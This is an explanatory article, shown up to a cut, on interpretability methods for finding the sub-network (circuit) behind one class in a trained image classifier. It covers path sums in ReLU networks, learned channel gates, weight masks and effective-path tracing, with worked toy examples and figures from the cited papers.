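# Extracting the sub-network that supports one class in a trained classifier, and tracing a changed input feature through it

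## Paths and sub-networks in a trained classifier

A neural network classifier takes an input, usually an image, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, truck or ankle boot. It computes these scores through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that series, called weights, are learned from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every number in it, but this is of limited help because an ordinary network has millions of weights and all the classes share every layer but the last. Researchers have tried to get around this by extracting a sub-network, a subset of the trained network that supports one class or one prediction, with its weights unchanged. They can then follow a changed pixel through that smaller part to the class score. Recent papers usually call such a part a circuit.

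### From an input to logits

The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, argued for using such neurons in deep networks and drew attention to the exact zeros they produce. A neuron whose output is zero on a given input is inactive on that input. Some papers call it dead, which is misleading because the same neuron may be active on another input.

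The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs, called logits, are raw scores that a formula then turns into probabilities without changing their order. The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means that neurons share weights. The network slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) describes the filters in the widely used VGG and ResNet families as mostly 3 by 3. Each filter produces one channel, which is a group of neurons that detect the same feature at different places.

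### The logit as a sum over paths

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two layers of two neurons each, and two classes, A and B:

- a1 = ReLU(x1) and a2 = ReLU(x2)
- b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and b2 = ReLU(a1 − 2·a2)
- A = b1 + 2·b2 and B = 0.5·b1 + 4·b2

At the input (1, 1), a1 and a2 both equal 1. Then b1 = 2, while the total for b2 is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The logits are A = 2 and B = 1, so the network predicts class A.

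The same result has another form. On any particular input a ReLU is only a switch: it multiplies its total by 1 if the total is positive and by 0 otherwise. Write s(b1) for the state of the switch in b1, and likewise for the other neurons. Substituting each layer into the next gives

A = s(b1)·[s(a1)·x1 + s(a2)·x2] + 2·s(b2)·[s(a1)·x1 − 2·s(a2)·x2].

Multiplied out, this is a sum of four terms, and each term belongs to one path: a chain of weights that leads from one input value through one neuron in each layer to one output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, state the general rule for networks without biases. For the logit of class c on input x it reads

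logit of c = Σ x(p) · W(p) · S(p, x), summed over all paths p that end at c.

Here x(p) is the input value at which the path starts, W(p) is the product of the weights along it, and S(p, x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is active on x and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one path. The small network has eight paths.

| Path | Product of weights | Active at (1, 1)? | Contribution |
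|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 → b1 → A | 1 | yes | 1 |
| x2 → a2 → b1 → A | 1 | yes | 1 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 → A | 2 | no | 0 |
| x2 → a2 → b2 → A | −4 | no | 0 |
| x1 → a1 → b1 → B | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| x2 → a2 → b1 → B | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 → B | 4 | no | 0 |
| x2 → a2 → b2 → B | −8 | no | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2 for A and 1 for B, as they should. The paths with the largest products of weights contribute nothing here, because they all run through b2. So one cannot tell from the weights alone which part of a network matters for a given image; one also has to know which neurons that image activates.

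Biases complicate the formula only slightly. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the full version, in which each bias starts a shorter path of its own, as if from an extra input with the value 1. Active paths can also partly cancel each other. In one of the paper's worked examples, two paths, each taken together with the bias at its start, contribute 3 and −1 to the same output, and the remaining biases add 1, so the output is 3.

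*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to most components of a modern convolutional network. A convolution is an ordinary layer in which many weights are equal. A skip connection, which carries a value past some layers, adds paths. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window, so the paths through the other values count as inactive. The framework does not cover attention, the central operation in vision transformers. Attention computes from each image how much one patch counts toward another, so that step of the path has no fixed weight.

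### Why nobody lists the paths

The formula is exact, but a network of realistic size has too many paths to evaluate one by one. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) counted the paths in several networks that take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 input values. A plain network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, ten classes and about 2 million parameters has 3,072 × 500 × 500 × 500 × 10 = 3.84 × 10¹² paths. A computer checking a billion paths per second would need a little over an hour. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network by current standards, has 2.24 × 10⁵³ paths, and the same computer would need more than 10³⁶ years.

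The number of paths depends more on a network's depth than on its number of parameters. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ paths, while the deeper ResNet-50 has fewer than a fifth as many parameters but 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ paths. Leaving out the inactive paths doesn't reduce the number enough to help much. If half the neurons in each hidden layer of the plain network were inactive, an eighth of its paths, or nearly 500 billion, would remain.

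Paths are easy to count even when there are too many to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues set every parameter to one and run the network once, so that each path contributes 1 and the outputs add up to the number of paths. Doing this with the existing connections of the small network, and with both inputs at 1, gives 1 for a1 and a2, 2 for b1 and b2, and 4 for A and B, for a total of eight paths. One pass can count all the paths together because they share neurons and connections. Practical extraction methods also rely on this sharing. They score or remove neurons, channels, weights or connections, and with each of these they keep or discard every path that runs through it.

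What remains is a union of paths, which is how Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, define their word "pathway". (Lim and colleagues use "path" itself for any connected set of hidden neurons, so the words do not carry over safely from one paper to another.)

### Unit, scope and replacement

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph and lets the user decide what the graph's nodes and edges represent. Anyone who extracts a sub-network also has to decide whether it should apply to one image or a whole class, and what to substitute for everything outside it.

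The unit may be as small as a single weight, as in the "effective path" of *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019). It may also be a channel, which includes all the weights into and out of its neurons. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) uses connections between larger components as the unit for vision transformers. Removing a connection disrupts the network less than removing a neuron. In the small network, for example, cutting the link from a2 to b2 leaves a2's route through b1 in place.

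Different images of the same class activate different neurons, so it matters whether a sub-network is extracted for one image or for the whole class. *EXP-CAM* (2025) works on one image at a time, ranking the channels of each convolutional block by how strongly they respond and keeping the top few. A class sub-network has to serve many images. One method learns a gate for each channel, a number that multiplies the channel to keep, weaken or remove it. Another merges sub-networks extracted from single inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, do this for language models, with a task in place of a class. They extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and keep the units that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits, half in their main results. At that threshold, a unit that is indispensable for a third of the examples and irrelevant to the others drops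 out, so a merged sub-network describes the typical case and can fail on particular ones.

The replacement value is the least visible of these decisions, and it can change the answer. A neuron outside the sub-network still has to pass some number to the next layer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe the usual options in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Zero is the simplest, but it is arbitrary and may push the rest of the network into a state that no real input produces. Using the neuron's average over a set of inputs, or its value on another input such as a copy of the image without the object, avoids much of this problem. Both of these options erase only the information that varies between inputs.

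In the small network at (1, 1), a2 has the value 1. Replacing it with 0 lowers b1 to 1 and raises b2 from 0 to ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The logits become A = 3 and B = 4.5, so the prediction flips to B. Replacing it with 0.5, which might be its average, gives b1 = 1.5 and leaves b2 at 0, so A wins by 1.5 to 0.75. The replacement value therefore determines whether an experimenter would conclude that the prediction depends on a2. Replacing a2 with 0 also illustrates a hazard that Khakzar and colleagues describe. A neuron that is inactive in the original network can become active once others are removed, and the reduced network then relies on a part that the full network did not use for that image.

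Miller and colleagues break this down further, into six choices, and compare seven earlier studies of transformers. No two studies made the same six choices, so scores from different papers are hard to compare even when they have the same name.

### Sufficient and necessary

A sub-network is sufficient if it preserves the output when everything outside it is replaced. It is necessary if the rest of the network cannot preserve the output without it. In the small network at (1, 1), the neurons a1, a2 and b1 are together sufficient, because setting b2 to zero leaves A at 2 and B at 1. The neuron b1 is also necessary, since both logits fall to 0 without it. Removing a1 lowers A from 2 to 1 and B from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a1 is necessary for the logit values but not for the prediction.

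Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two hypothetical cases. If a component C responds only when both A and B do, A is necessary, but restoring A alone does not make C respond. If C responds when either A or B does, A is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing because B still activates C. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from language models in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the removed component's contribution, so a removal test understated that component's importance but did not hide it completely.

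*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states this as a theorem. The effect of inserting a component's value from another input depends on the difference between the two values, while the effect of deleting the component depends on its present value. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. For example, the neuron b2 is 0 at (1, 1), so deleting it does nothing, but setting it to 1 and leaving b1 alone makes B win by 5 to 4.

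Image classifiers show the same split. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) studies small convolutional networks built by averaging ten copies, each trained on data with a different mix of classes. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, 19 of the 448 channels were enough to classify every trouser image correctly, and without them the network got none right. For ankle boots, 26 channels were enough for 100% accuracy, but the network still recognised 85.8% of the boots without them. The paper attributes this to redundant routes, which an easy task allows.

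The paper also reports that a network for photographs of animals and vehicles classified none of its cat images correctly, while 41 of its channels, run alone, classified all of them correctly. The paper takes this as evidence of a working cat circuit that the full network fails to use. This may be true, but the score covers only cat images, so a sub-network that returned "cat" for every picture would also reach 100%. Removing the channels to test whether they are necessary is uninformative, because accuracy was already zero before the removal. In either case, the 41 channels do not reproduce the full network's behaviour on cats.

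For that reason many researchers measure sufficiency against the model's own output instead of the correct label. A sub-network is faithful if it gives nearly the same output as the full model when everything outside it has been replaced. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

faithfulness = (output of the sub-network − output with everything replaced) / (output of the full model − output with everything replaced).

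In the small network, with zeros as the replacement and A as the output, the set a1, a2, b1 scores (2 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1. Without a2, the set scores 0.5. Necessity must also be measured against a baseline, because removing any large part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore also remove a random set of the same size and mix of components, and count only the accuracy lost beyond what the random removal causes.

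The full model passes both tests trivially, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, so a useful sub-network must also be small. "As small as possible" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a toy model that combines six components by exclusive or, an operation on bits under which two equal bits cancel. The model's output always equals its second input, x2. The first component carries x2, the second and third each carry x1, and the fourth carries the exclusive or of x1 and x2. Components one, two and three together are faithful, and removing any single one of them breaks the match. But removing both two and three leaves component one, which is faithful by itself. A search that removes one component at a time, and stops when every further removal would break the match, can therefore end with three components when one is enough. Components two and four are also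 faithful as a pair, and removing either breaks the match. This pair doesn't include component one, so two sub-networks with no components in common can each reproduce the model's output exactly.

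## Learning which channels and weights a class needs

The toy model of Hadad and colleagues has six components and therefore 64 subsets, few enough to test one by one. VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels and therefore about 2^4,000 subsets, too many to test. Removing one channel at a time is feasible but can stop too early. A common alternative is to give every channel a gate that can take any value between off and on. The weights stay fixed while all the gates are adjusted together by gradient descent, the same procedure that trained the weights.

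### Gates for a single image

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, built such a method and named it Distillation Guided Routing. Distillation means training one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Here the second network is simply the first one with gates in it. For a given image, the full model assigns probability p(i) to class i and the gated model assigns q(i). The method looks for gates that minimise

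− Σ p(i) · log q(i) + 0.05 · Σ λ(k),

where the first sum runs over the classes and the second over the channels, and λ(k) is the gate of channel k. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each gate. It pulls a small gate down as hard as a large one, so a gate with little effect on the prediction goes all the way to zero.

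Gates must be non-negative, because a negative gate would reverse the sign of a channel's output and disturb the layers above. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the method also works on images that the network misclassifies.

For each image the search runs as follows:

1. Set every gate to 1, which gives the full model, and record the predicted class.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each gate, and move all the gates a little in the direction that lowers it. The step size is 0.1, and each step carries over nine tenths of the previous one (a momentum of 0.9).
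3. Set any gate below 0 to 0, and any gate above 10 to 10.
4. If the predicted class is still the same and the loss is the lowest so far, store the gates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and return the stored gates. If no set of gates kept the prediction, return all gates at 1.

Channels whose gates end above zero count as critical. If a channel has no effect on the prediction, only the penalty moves its gate, and with these settings the gate takes 29 steps to fall from 1 to 0, so a search of 30 steps is barely long enough. After 20 steps the gate would still be at about 0.4, and the channel would count as critical. The share of channels kept therefore depends partly on when the search stops.

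Gates can also rise above 1. Wang and colleagues allow this so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones, but the gated network can then match the full model's logits while using the inputs differently. In the small network of the previous section, at the input (1, 1), suppose a1 and b1 have gates of √2 (about 1.41), and a2 and b2 have gates of 0. Then b1 outputs √2, its gate raises this to 2, and the logits are A = 2 and B = 1, exactly as in the full model. The gates add up to 2.83 instead of 4, so the penalty is lower than at the starting point. But x1 now contributes all of the logit A, whereas x1 and x2 each contribute 1 in the full model. With on-off gates, the same two neurons would give only A = 1 and B = 0.5.

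Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with two simpler searches. Each repeatedly removes 2% of the remaining weights or channels, choosing those with the smallest weights or the weakest activations, and stops when the prediction changes. The results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 come from the paper's supplementary material.

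| Network | Top-5 accuracy, full model | Top-5 accuracy, gated | Share kept, gated | Share kept, removal by weights | Share kept, removal by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.99% | 88.54% | 13.51% | 89.23% | 88.77% |
| AlexNet | 78.65% | 77.21% | 22.43% | 93.20% | 88.13% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.58% | 89.14% | 12.02% | not tested | 72.32% |

Top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five highest logits, is the informative figure here. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest logit, stays at 70.79% for VGG-16 under all three methods because each search accepts only sub-networks that keep the prediction. ResNet-50 has gates only at the ends of its 16 blocks, so its 12% is a share of those outputs, not of all the channels in the network.

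The gap between 13.5% and 89% is large, but the simpler searches are weak baselines. They remove 2% per round, so a share of 89% means that the prediction changed after about six rounds. Both rank parts by size alone, regardless of class, and neither can amplify what it keeps. The comparison shows that large weights and strong activations are poor guides to what a prediction needs, but not that 13.5% of the channels would be enough at their original strength.

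An ablation gives better evidence that the selected channels matter. For each image, Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates in the full VGG-16, which is five or six channels, or 0.13% of the total. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. Switching off all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero, but that result is hard to interpret without removing the same number of random channels for comparison. This comparison matters less for the smaller ablation, since losing five or six random channels out of 4,000 would probably do little. The experiment doesn't show whether these few channels serve the image's own class or nearly every class.

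The gates themselves suggest that class matters. When Wang and colleagues grouped images by their gates in one layer at a time, the groups matched the true classes better in the upper layers than in the lower ones, although the search had never used a label. Within a class the gates also varied with the scene. Images of the tench, a freshwater fish, fell into side views of the fish, anglers squatting with their catch, and a group of awkward cases. (The gates also differ between normal and adversarial images, which a later section takes up.)

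### One set of gates for a class

A class sub-network has to serve the side views and the anglers alike. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, adapted the method by learning one set of gates per ImageNet class, for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the cross-entropy over 1,000 classes with a binary cross-entropy on a single logit. Let s be the full model's logit for the class, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and let t be the same quantity for the gated model. The loss on one image is

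− s · log t − (1 − s) · log(1 − t),

to which they again add an L1 penalty on the gates. It is smallest when t equals s.

The training images matter as much as the formula. If they all came from the class, a sub-network could score well by giving every picture a high logit, which is the weakness of the cat circuit in the previous section. If they were drawn evenly from ImageNet, only one in a thousand would belong to the class, and a sub-network that always gave a low logit could score nearly as well as one that recognized the class. Wang, Hu and Su therefore used 1,000 images of the class and 1,000 random images from all the other classes, drawn afresh for each pass. They made five passes in batches of 64, or about 160 gradient steps per class, and chose the gates with the lowest loss among those that kept less than half of the channels.

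Using a single logit simplifies the search but does not ensure that the sub-network predicts the class, because the loss ignores the other 999 logits and one of them could exceed the class's own. Nor is s the probability that the full model assigns to the class. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to both A and B in the small network leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises σ(A) from 0.88 to 0.999. Wang, Hu and Su rely on the observation that the full model already separates one class from the rest well when they apply σ to that class's logit alone.

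They use the sub-networks to sharpen saliency maps (images that mark the pixels a prediction depends on) and to detect adversarial images, but they do not report how accurately each sub-network classifies. Improvement on those two tasks is useful, but it is indirect evidence that the gates have found what the full model uses for the class.

### Masks on single weights

A channel gate acts on all of a channel's outgoing weights together. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) consider units of this size too coarse, because two functions can run through the same neuron but use different weights. In their view, a neuron can do little more than pass signals along. They therefore learn a mask that assigns a zero or one to every weight in the network.

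Gradient descent can't directly learn a mask of zeros and ones, because those values don't change smoothly. Csordás and colleagues instead learn a probability of keeping each weight, which starts at 0.9. At every step they sample several masks from these probabilities, run the network with them, and compute the loss on the chosen task. They ignore the rounding to 0 or 1 when computing the update, a shortcut known as the straight-through estimator. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight's probability stays high only if the task needs that weight. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds one half.

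They restricted the mask to zeros and ones to avoid the amplification described above. A continuous mask could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes. They tune the strength of the penalty using a mask trained on the complete task. They raise the penalty until performance starts to drop, then lower it until performance is adequate again, for example above 95% of the original.

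Csordás and colleagues ran their experiment on image classes with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a control mask on all ten classes, then trained ten more masks, each without the images of one class. A mask trained without a class should exclude the weights that only that class needs. To make sure that the effect came from the layers that detect features, they kept the control mask in the output layer, which preserved the missing class's connections to its logit.

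In a simple convolutional network, removing the weights specific to one class reduced performance on that class by 40 to 60%, with little loss on the others. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% validation accuracy, the drop was almost 100%. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the weights specific to cats improved recognition of dogs, and removing those specific to dogs improved recognition of cats.

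This much specialisation is surprising in networks whose classes share every layer but the last. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, seems to contribute to it, since the drops were roughly 30 to 40% smaller in the same simple network trained without dropout. The procedure may also exaggerate the effect. With no airplanes in the training images, an airplane prediction is always a mistake, so the search favours removing weights that raise the airplane logit. The missing weights are therefore those that the other nine classes don't need or are classified more accurately without, which is a slightly different set from the weights the full model uses to recognise airplanes.

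A more basic worry is that a mask may create an ability instead of finding one, because choosing which of millions of weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes work in which Zhou and colleagues masked networks with random, untrained weights and reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Those networks had not been trained on the classes, so all of the accuracy came from the choice of which weights to keep.

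In a direct comparison in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, so the two differ at least in degree. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a mask changes what the masked layers compute. They applied a finished mask to only about half of the layers and left the rest of the network whole. If the mask had changed the computation, the masked layers' output should no longer have been suitable input for the unmasked layers. In nearly all their tests, accuracy dropped only a little. The exception was a large network for adding numbers. They suspect that it solves the task along several parallel routes, which a half-applied mask cuts in the middle.

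They also tested a case with a known answer. They edited the weights of a network that adds two pairs of numbers so that both additions had to use the same hidden layers, and the masks for the two additions then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. So a mask can recover real structure, but the result on random networks shows that good performance under a mask doesn't prove that it has.

### Keeping the output with inactive neurons

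The main objection to choosing a sub-network by its output is that removing parts of a network can switch on inactive neurons, as Khakzar and colleagues describe. A search may keep such a neuron because it restores the output, even though it contributed nothing to the full model's output on the same image.

They demonstrate this with a search they designed to go wrong. It scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which approximates how much the output would change without the neuron. The search then removes the neuron with the lowest score above zero, so it keeps every inactive neuron, whose score is zero. An ordinary search would remove the lowest-scoring neurons, starting with the inactive ones.

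The small network shows how this plays out. At (1, 1), with A as the output, the scores are 1 for a1, 1 for a2, 2 for b1 and 0 for b2. Suppose the search breaks the tie by removing a2. Then b1 falls to 1 and the total for b2 rises from −1 to 1, so b2 switches on. The scores are now 3 for a1, 1 for b1 and 2 for b2, and the search removes b1. Only a1 and b2 remain, and the logits are

A = 2·b2 = 2 and B = 4·b2 = 4.

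The logit A has the same value as in the full model. In the full model, it came entirely through b1, but in this sub-network it comes entirely through b2, along a path that contributes 0 in the full model. Testing only the logit A would give this sub-network a perfect score.

How far this affects the gate methods depends on what they compare. Distillation Guided Routing would reject a1 and b2, because B has risen from 1 to 4 and the prediction has flipped. The class version compares only the logit of its class, so it would accept them on this image. Training on varied images helps protect it, because a coincidental match on one image tends to fail on others. For example, the full model gives A = 3 at the input (1, 0) and A = 1 at (0, 1), while the sub-network gives 2 and 0. This is one reason to learn gates for a class rather than for a single image.

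Coincidences are easier to find in a large network, where a search can combine thousands of inactive neurons. Khakzar and colleagues extracted sub-networks from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. In the sub-networks from the deliberately bad search, about 69% of the neurons had been inactive in the full model. With Distillation Guided Routing and gates started at 1, the figure was about 8%. Nobody would use the bad search in practice, so the 69% shows only what the objective permits, while the 8% is the relevant figure for the published method and a much weaker criticism of it.

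The same thing can happen when an experimenter patches activations instead of removing neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes a linear network that copies its input x into two of three hidden values, so that the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The first value does not affect the output, and the second would, but it is always 0. If x = 1 and the experimenter patches in the state for x = 3 only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3. A successful patch should produce this output, but here it results from changing the second value, which never varies in normal use.

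*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that looking for unusually large activations can miss such cases, because a learned edit of this kind is no larger than the natural difference between the two hidden states.

### What starting at 1 repairs

Wang and colleagues start all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. Khakzar and colleagues found that starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 instead produced sub-networks that differed much more from the set of neurons active in the full model. They also generated images to maximize the network's response using only the sub-network. These images looked like noise when the gates started at random values, but still showed traces of the original picture when the gates started at 1.

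A gate multiplies its neuron's output, so if that output is 0, changing the gate changes nothing and only the penalty acts on it. With all gates at 1, the search begins in the same state as the full model, and the penalty shrinks the gate of every inactive neuron from the first step. Random starting gates change the network's state before the search begins. In the small network at (1, 1), b2 switches on whenever the gate of a2 is less than half the gate of a1, which happens in a quarter of random starts. With gates starting at 1, a1 and a2 receive identical updates, so b2 never switches on and its gate falls to zero.

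The protection weakens as the search moves away from its starting point. For example, at the input (1, 0.6), the total for b2 is only −0.2. Because a2 now contributes less than a1, its gate tends to fall faster, and b2 switches on once the gate of a2 is below five sixths of the gate of a1. In this network, minimising the loss would then close the gate of b2, because b2 favours class B. In a large network, some newly active neurons happen to support the prediction, so their gates stay open. These neurons presumably account for the remaining 8%. Selecting neurons by their contribution in the full model, as described in the next section, excludes them from the start, because they are inactive there and contribute zero.

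Starting at 1 also doesn't prevent active neurons from changing roles, and counting inactive neurons wouldn't detect such changes. For example, a1 and b1, which have √2 gates, are both active in the full model, but the sub-network still misrepresents where A comes from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found similar changes in small language models trained to have few nonzero weights. In one case, a component responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the sub-network, with the opposite sign.

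Drori also searched for a sub-network that performs a nonsense task, producing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one instead of "he" and "she". About 30 components were enough for more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed around 10 for a similar loss. These experiments optimized the masks for a prescribed answer rather than the model's own output. Both gate methods above use the model's output as their target, so they would not learn a task that the model doesn't perform, but they could still reproduce its answer in a different way from the full model.

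A comment on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which the output must hold whenever random parts outside the sub-network, or parts chosen to make the test harder, are removed, not just when everything outside it is removed. In the small network, keeping a1 and b2 gives A = 2 when both a2 and b1 are removed, but A is 3 when only a2 is removed and 0 when only b1 is removed. The apparent match therefore depends on the two removals cancelling. The set a1, a2 and b1 passes the stricter test because removing b2 doesn't change the logits.

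### Class masks in a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applies several of these lessons to class masks for vision transformers. The masks cover 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III, and each keeps a subset of 74,160 components. As in the 2019 method, half of the training images belong to the class. But the loss compares the class logit with the highest of the other logits, so a rise in B like the one above would count against the sub-network. The target is whether the full model predicts the class, regardless of the image's true label. Components outside the sub-network are set to their average values instead of zero.

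Transformers also need their own safeguard because their layers include LayerNorm, which divides activations by their overall size. When most components are missing, the activations shrink and LayerNorm enlarges what is left, much as gates above 1 do. Zhang therefore keeps LayerNorm from dividing by less than it would in the full model.

When trimmed to the fidelity chosen for comparing models, the average class sub-network contains 15.0% of the components. Before trimming, the sub-networks agreed with their models about whether to predict the class on about 90% of test images, while random sub-networks of the same size reached at most 67.9%. The 15.0% share is close to the 13.5% for VGG-16, but both depend on the choices made in the search and may be far from the smallest possible. In a separate check, Zhang doubled the penalty and obtained equally faithful sub-networks with 7.3 percentage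 points fewer components on 18 of 20 classes. The order of the training images also affected the size.

The strongest evidence for these masks comes from an experiment that their training did not optimise for. Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights by a general rule that ignores classes, which damaged some classes badly. For each class, Zhang then restored only the removed weights inside that class's sub-network, a few percent of the weights in the transformer's blocks. This recovered 93% of the lost log-probability, summed over the 100 classes. Accuracy on the American alligator fell from 92% to 48% after the removal and returned to 92% after the repair. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' sub-networks, or between randomly chosen components, recovered at most 42% of the total lost log-probability. Unlike the match between a1 and b2, the repair could not depend on silencing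 everything outside the sub-network, because the rest of the network kept running throughout.

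## Tracing contributions back from the class output

Learning gates or masks requires changing the network repeatedly and keeping whatever preserves the output. Tracing contributions takes less computation. This method runs the image through the unchanged network once, records every activation, and works backwards from the class logit to the neurons and weights that contributed to it. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so the method also avoids Khakzar and colleagues' objection to searches based only on the output.

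### The effective path

The "effective path" of *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* follows this idea most directly. Its model is a technique from compilers, which record the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often. For one image the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. For each neuron kept so far in the current layer, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it carries.
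3. Sort these products from largest to smallest, and keep the fewest whose sum reaches a fraction θ of the neuron's value.
4. Keep the neurons from which those connections come, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down until the input.

In symbols, if z is a neuron's total before ReLU, the method looks for the smallest set K of incoming connections with

Σ w(k) · a(k) ≥ θ · z, summed over k in K,

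where w(k) is the weight of a connection and a(k) is the activation at its lower end. The rule has no term for the bias. If a large positive bias supplies most of z, the products may never reach the threshold, and the programmer has to decide what happens then.

The method needs only small adjustments for convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, it ranks only the products from the neuron's window. In max-pooling, it keeps the largest input, and it treats average pooling as a layer with equal weights. With a skip connection, it keeps a neuron if that neuron is selected through either of the two layers it feeds.

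In the small network at (1, 1), the predicted class is A, with a logit of 2. With θ = 0.5, the threshold for A is 1. The products are 2 from b1 and 0 from b2, so b1 is enough. The threshold for b1 is also 1, and a1 and a2 each supply exactly 1, so either is enough, and the rule has no tie-breaker. If the program takes the first one in its list, it keeps a1, and the effective path is x1 → a1 → b1 → A, which has three of the network's ten connections. With θ = 1, both a1 and a2 are needed to reach the threshold for b1, so the path has five connections and includes both inputs.

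Breaking the tie this way means that the path with θ = 0.5 keeps x1 and drops x2, the more important input. As shown earlier, setting either a2 or x2 to 0 flips the prediction, while setting either a1 or x1 to 0 does not. Exact ties are rare in a real network, but near-ties are hard to avoid among hundreds or thousands of products, and they make the path sensitive to small changes. For example, the path runs through a1 at (1, 0.9) but through a2 at (0.9, 1).

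A threshold of one half guarantees much less than half of the logit, because it applies to one neuron at a time and the retained fractions multiply from layer to layer. If every kept neuron retained exactly half its value through the 16 weight layers of VGG-16, the kept paths would carry (1/2)^16 of the logit, or about 0.0015%, ignoring biases. An effective path marks the largest contributions at each step, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the logit when run alone.

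An image's effective path is a list of connections that are either in or out, so paths from different images are easy to merge by taking their union. With θ = 0.5, the union over all training images of all classes contained these shares of the connections:

| Network | Share kept |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

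So in each of these networks, more than half the connections were not among the largest contributors for any training image. The figure for VGG-16 is close to the 13.5% of channels that gates kept, but the two can't be compared directly, because the gates kept that share for a single image and a channel includes many connections. The share of connections in the path also depends heavily on θ. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.3 shrinks the path to about a tenth of its size.

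To show that the path matters, the paper reports that accuracy drops as soon as parts of it are switched off. It gives no figures for the drop and does not compare it with the effect of switching off random connections. The experiment also tests only whether the path is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. The speed advantage is better documented. Extraction for one image took 1.4 seconds on AlexNet and 68 seconds on ResNet-50, compared with 106 and 406 seconds for learned gates.

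### Scoring neurons by their contribution

The effective path makes a separate decision at each neuron, based on the layer just below. Khakzar and colleagues instead score every neuron by its effect on the final output y, then keep the neurons with the highest scores. They use two scores. One is the activation times the gradient, which also ranked the neurons in their deliberately bad search:

c = |a · ∂y/∂a|,

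where a is the neuron's activation. Measuring exactly how much y changes without the neuron would take a separate run for every neuron, while this approximation takes a single pass through the network and back.

The other score uses integrated gradients:

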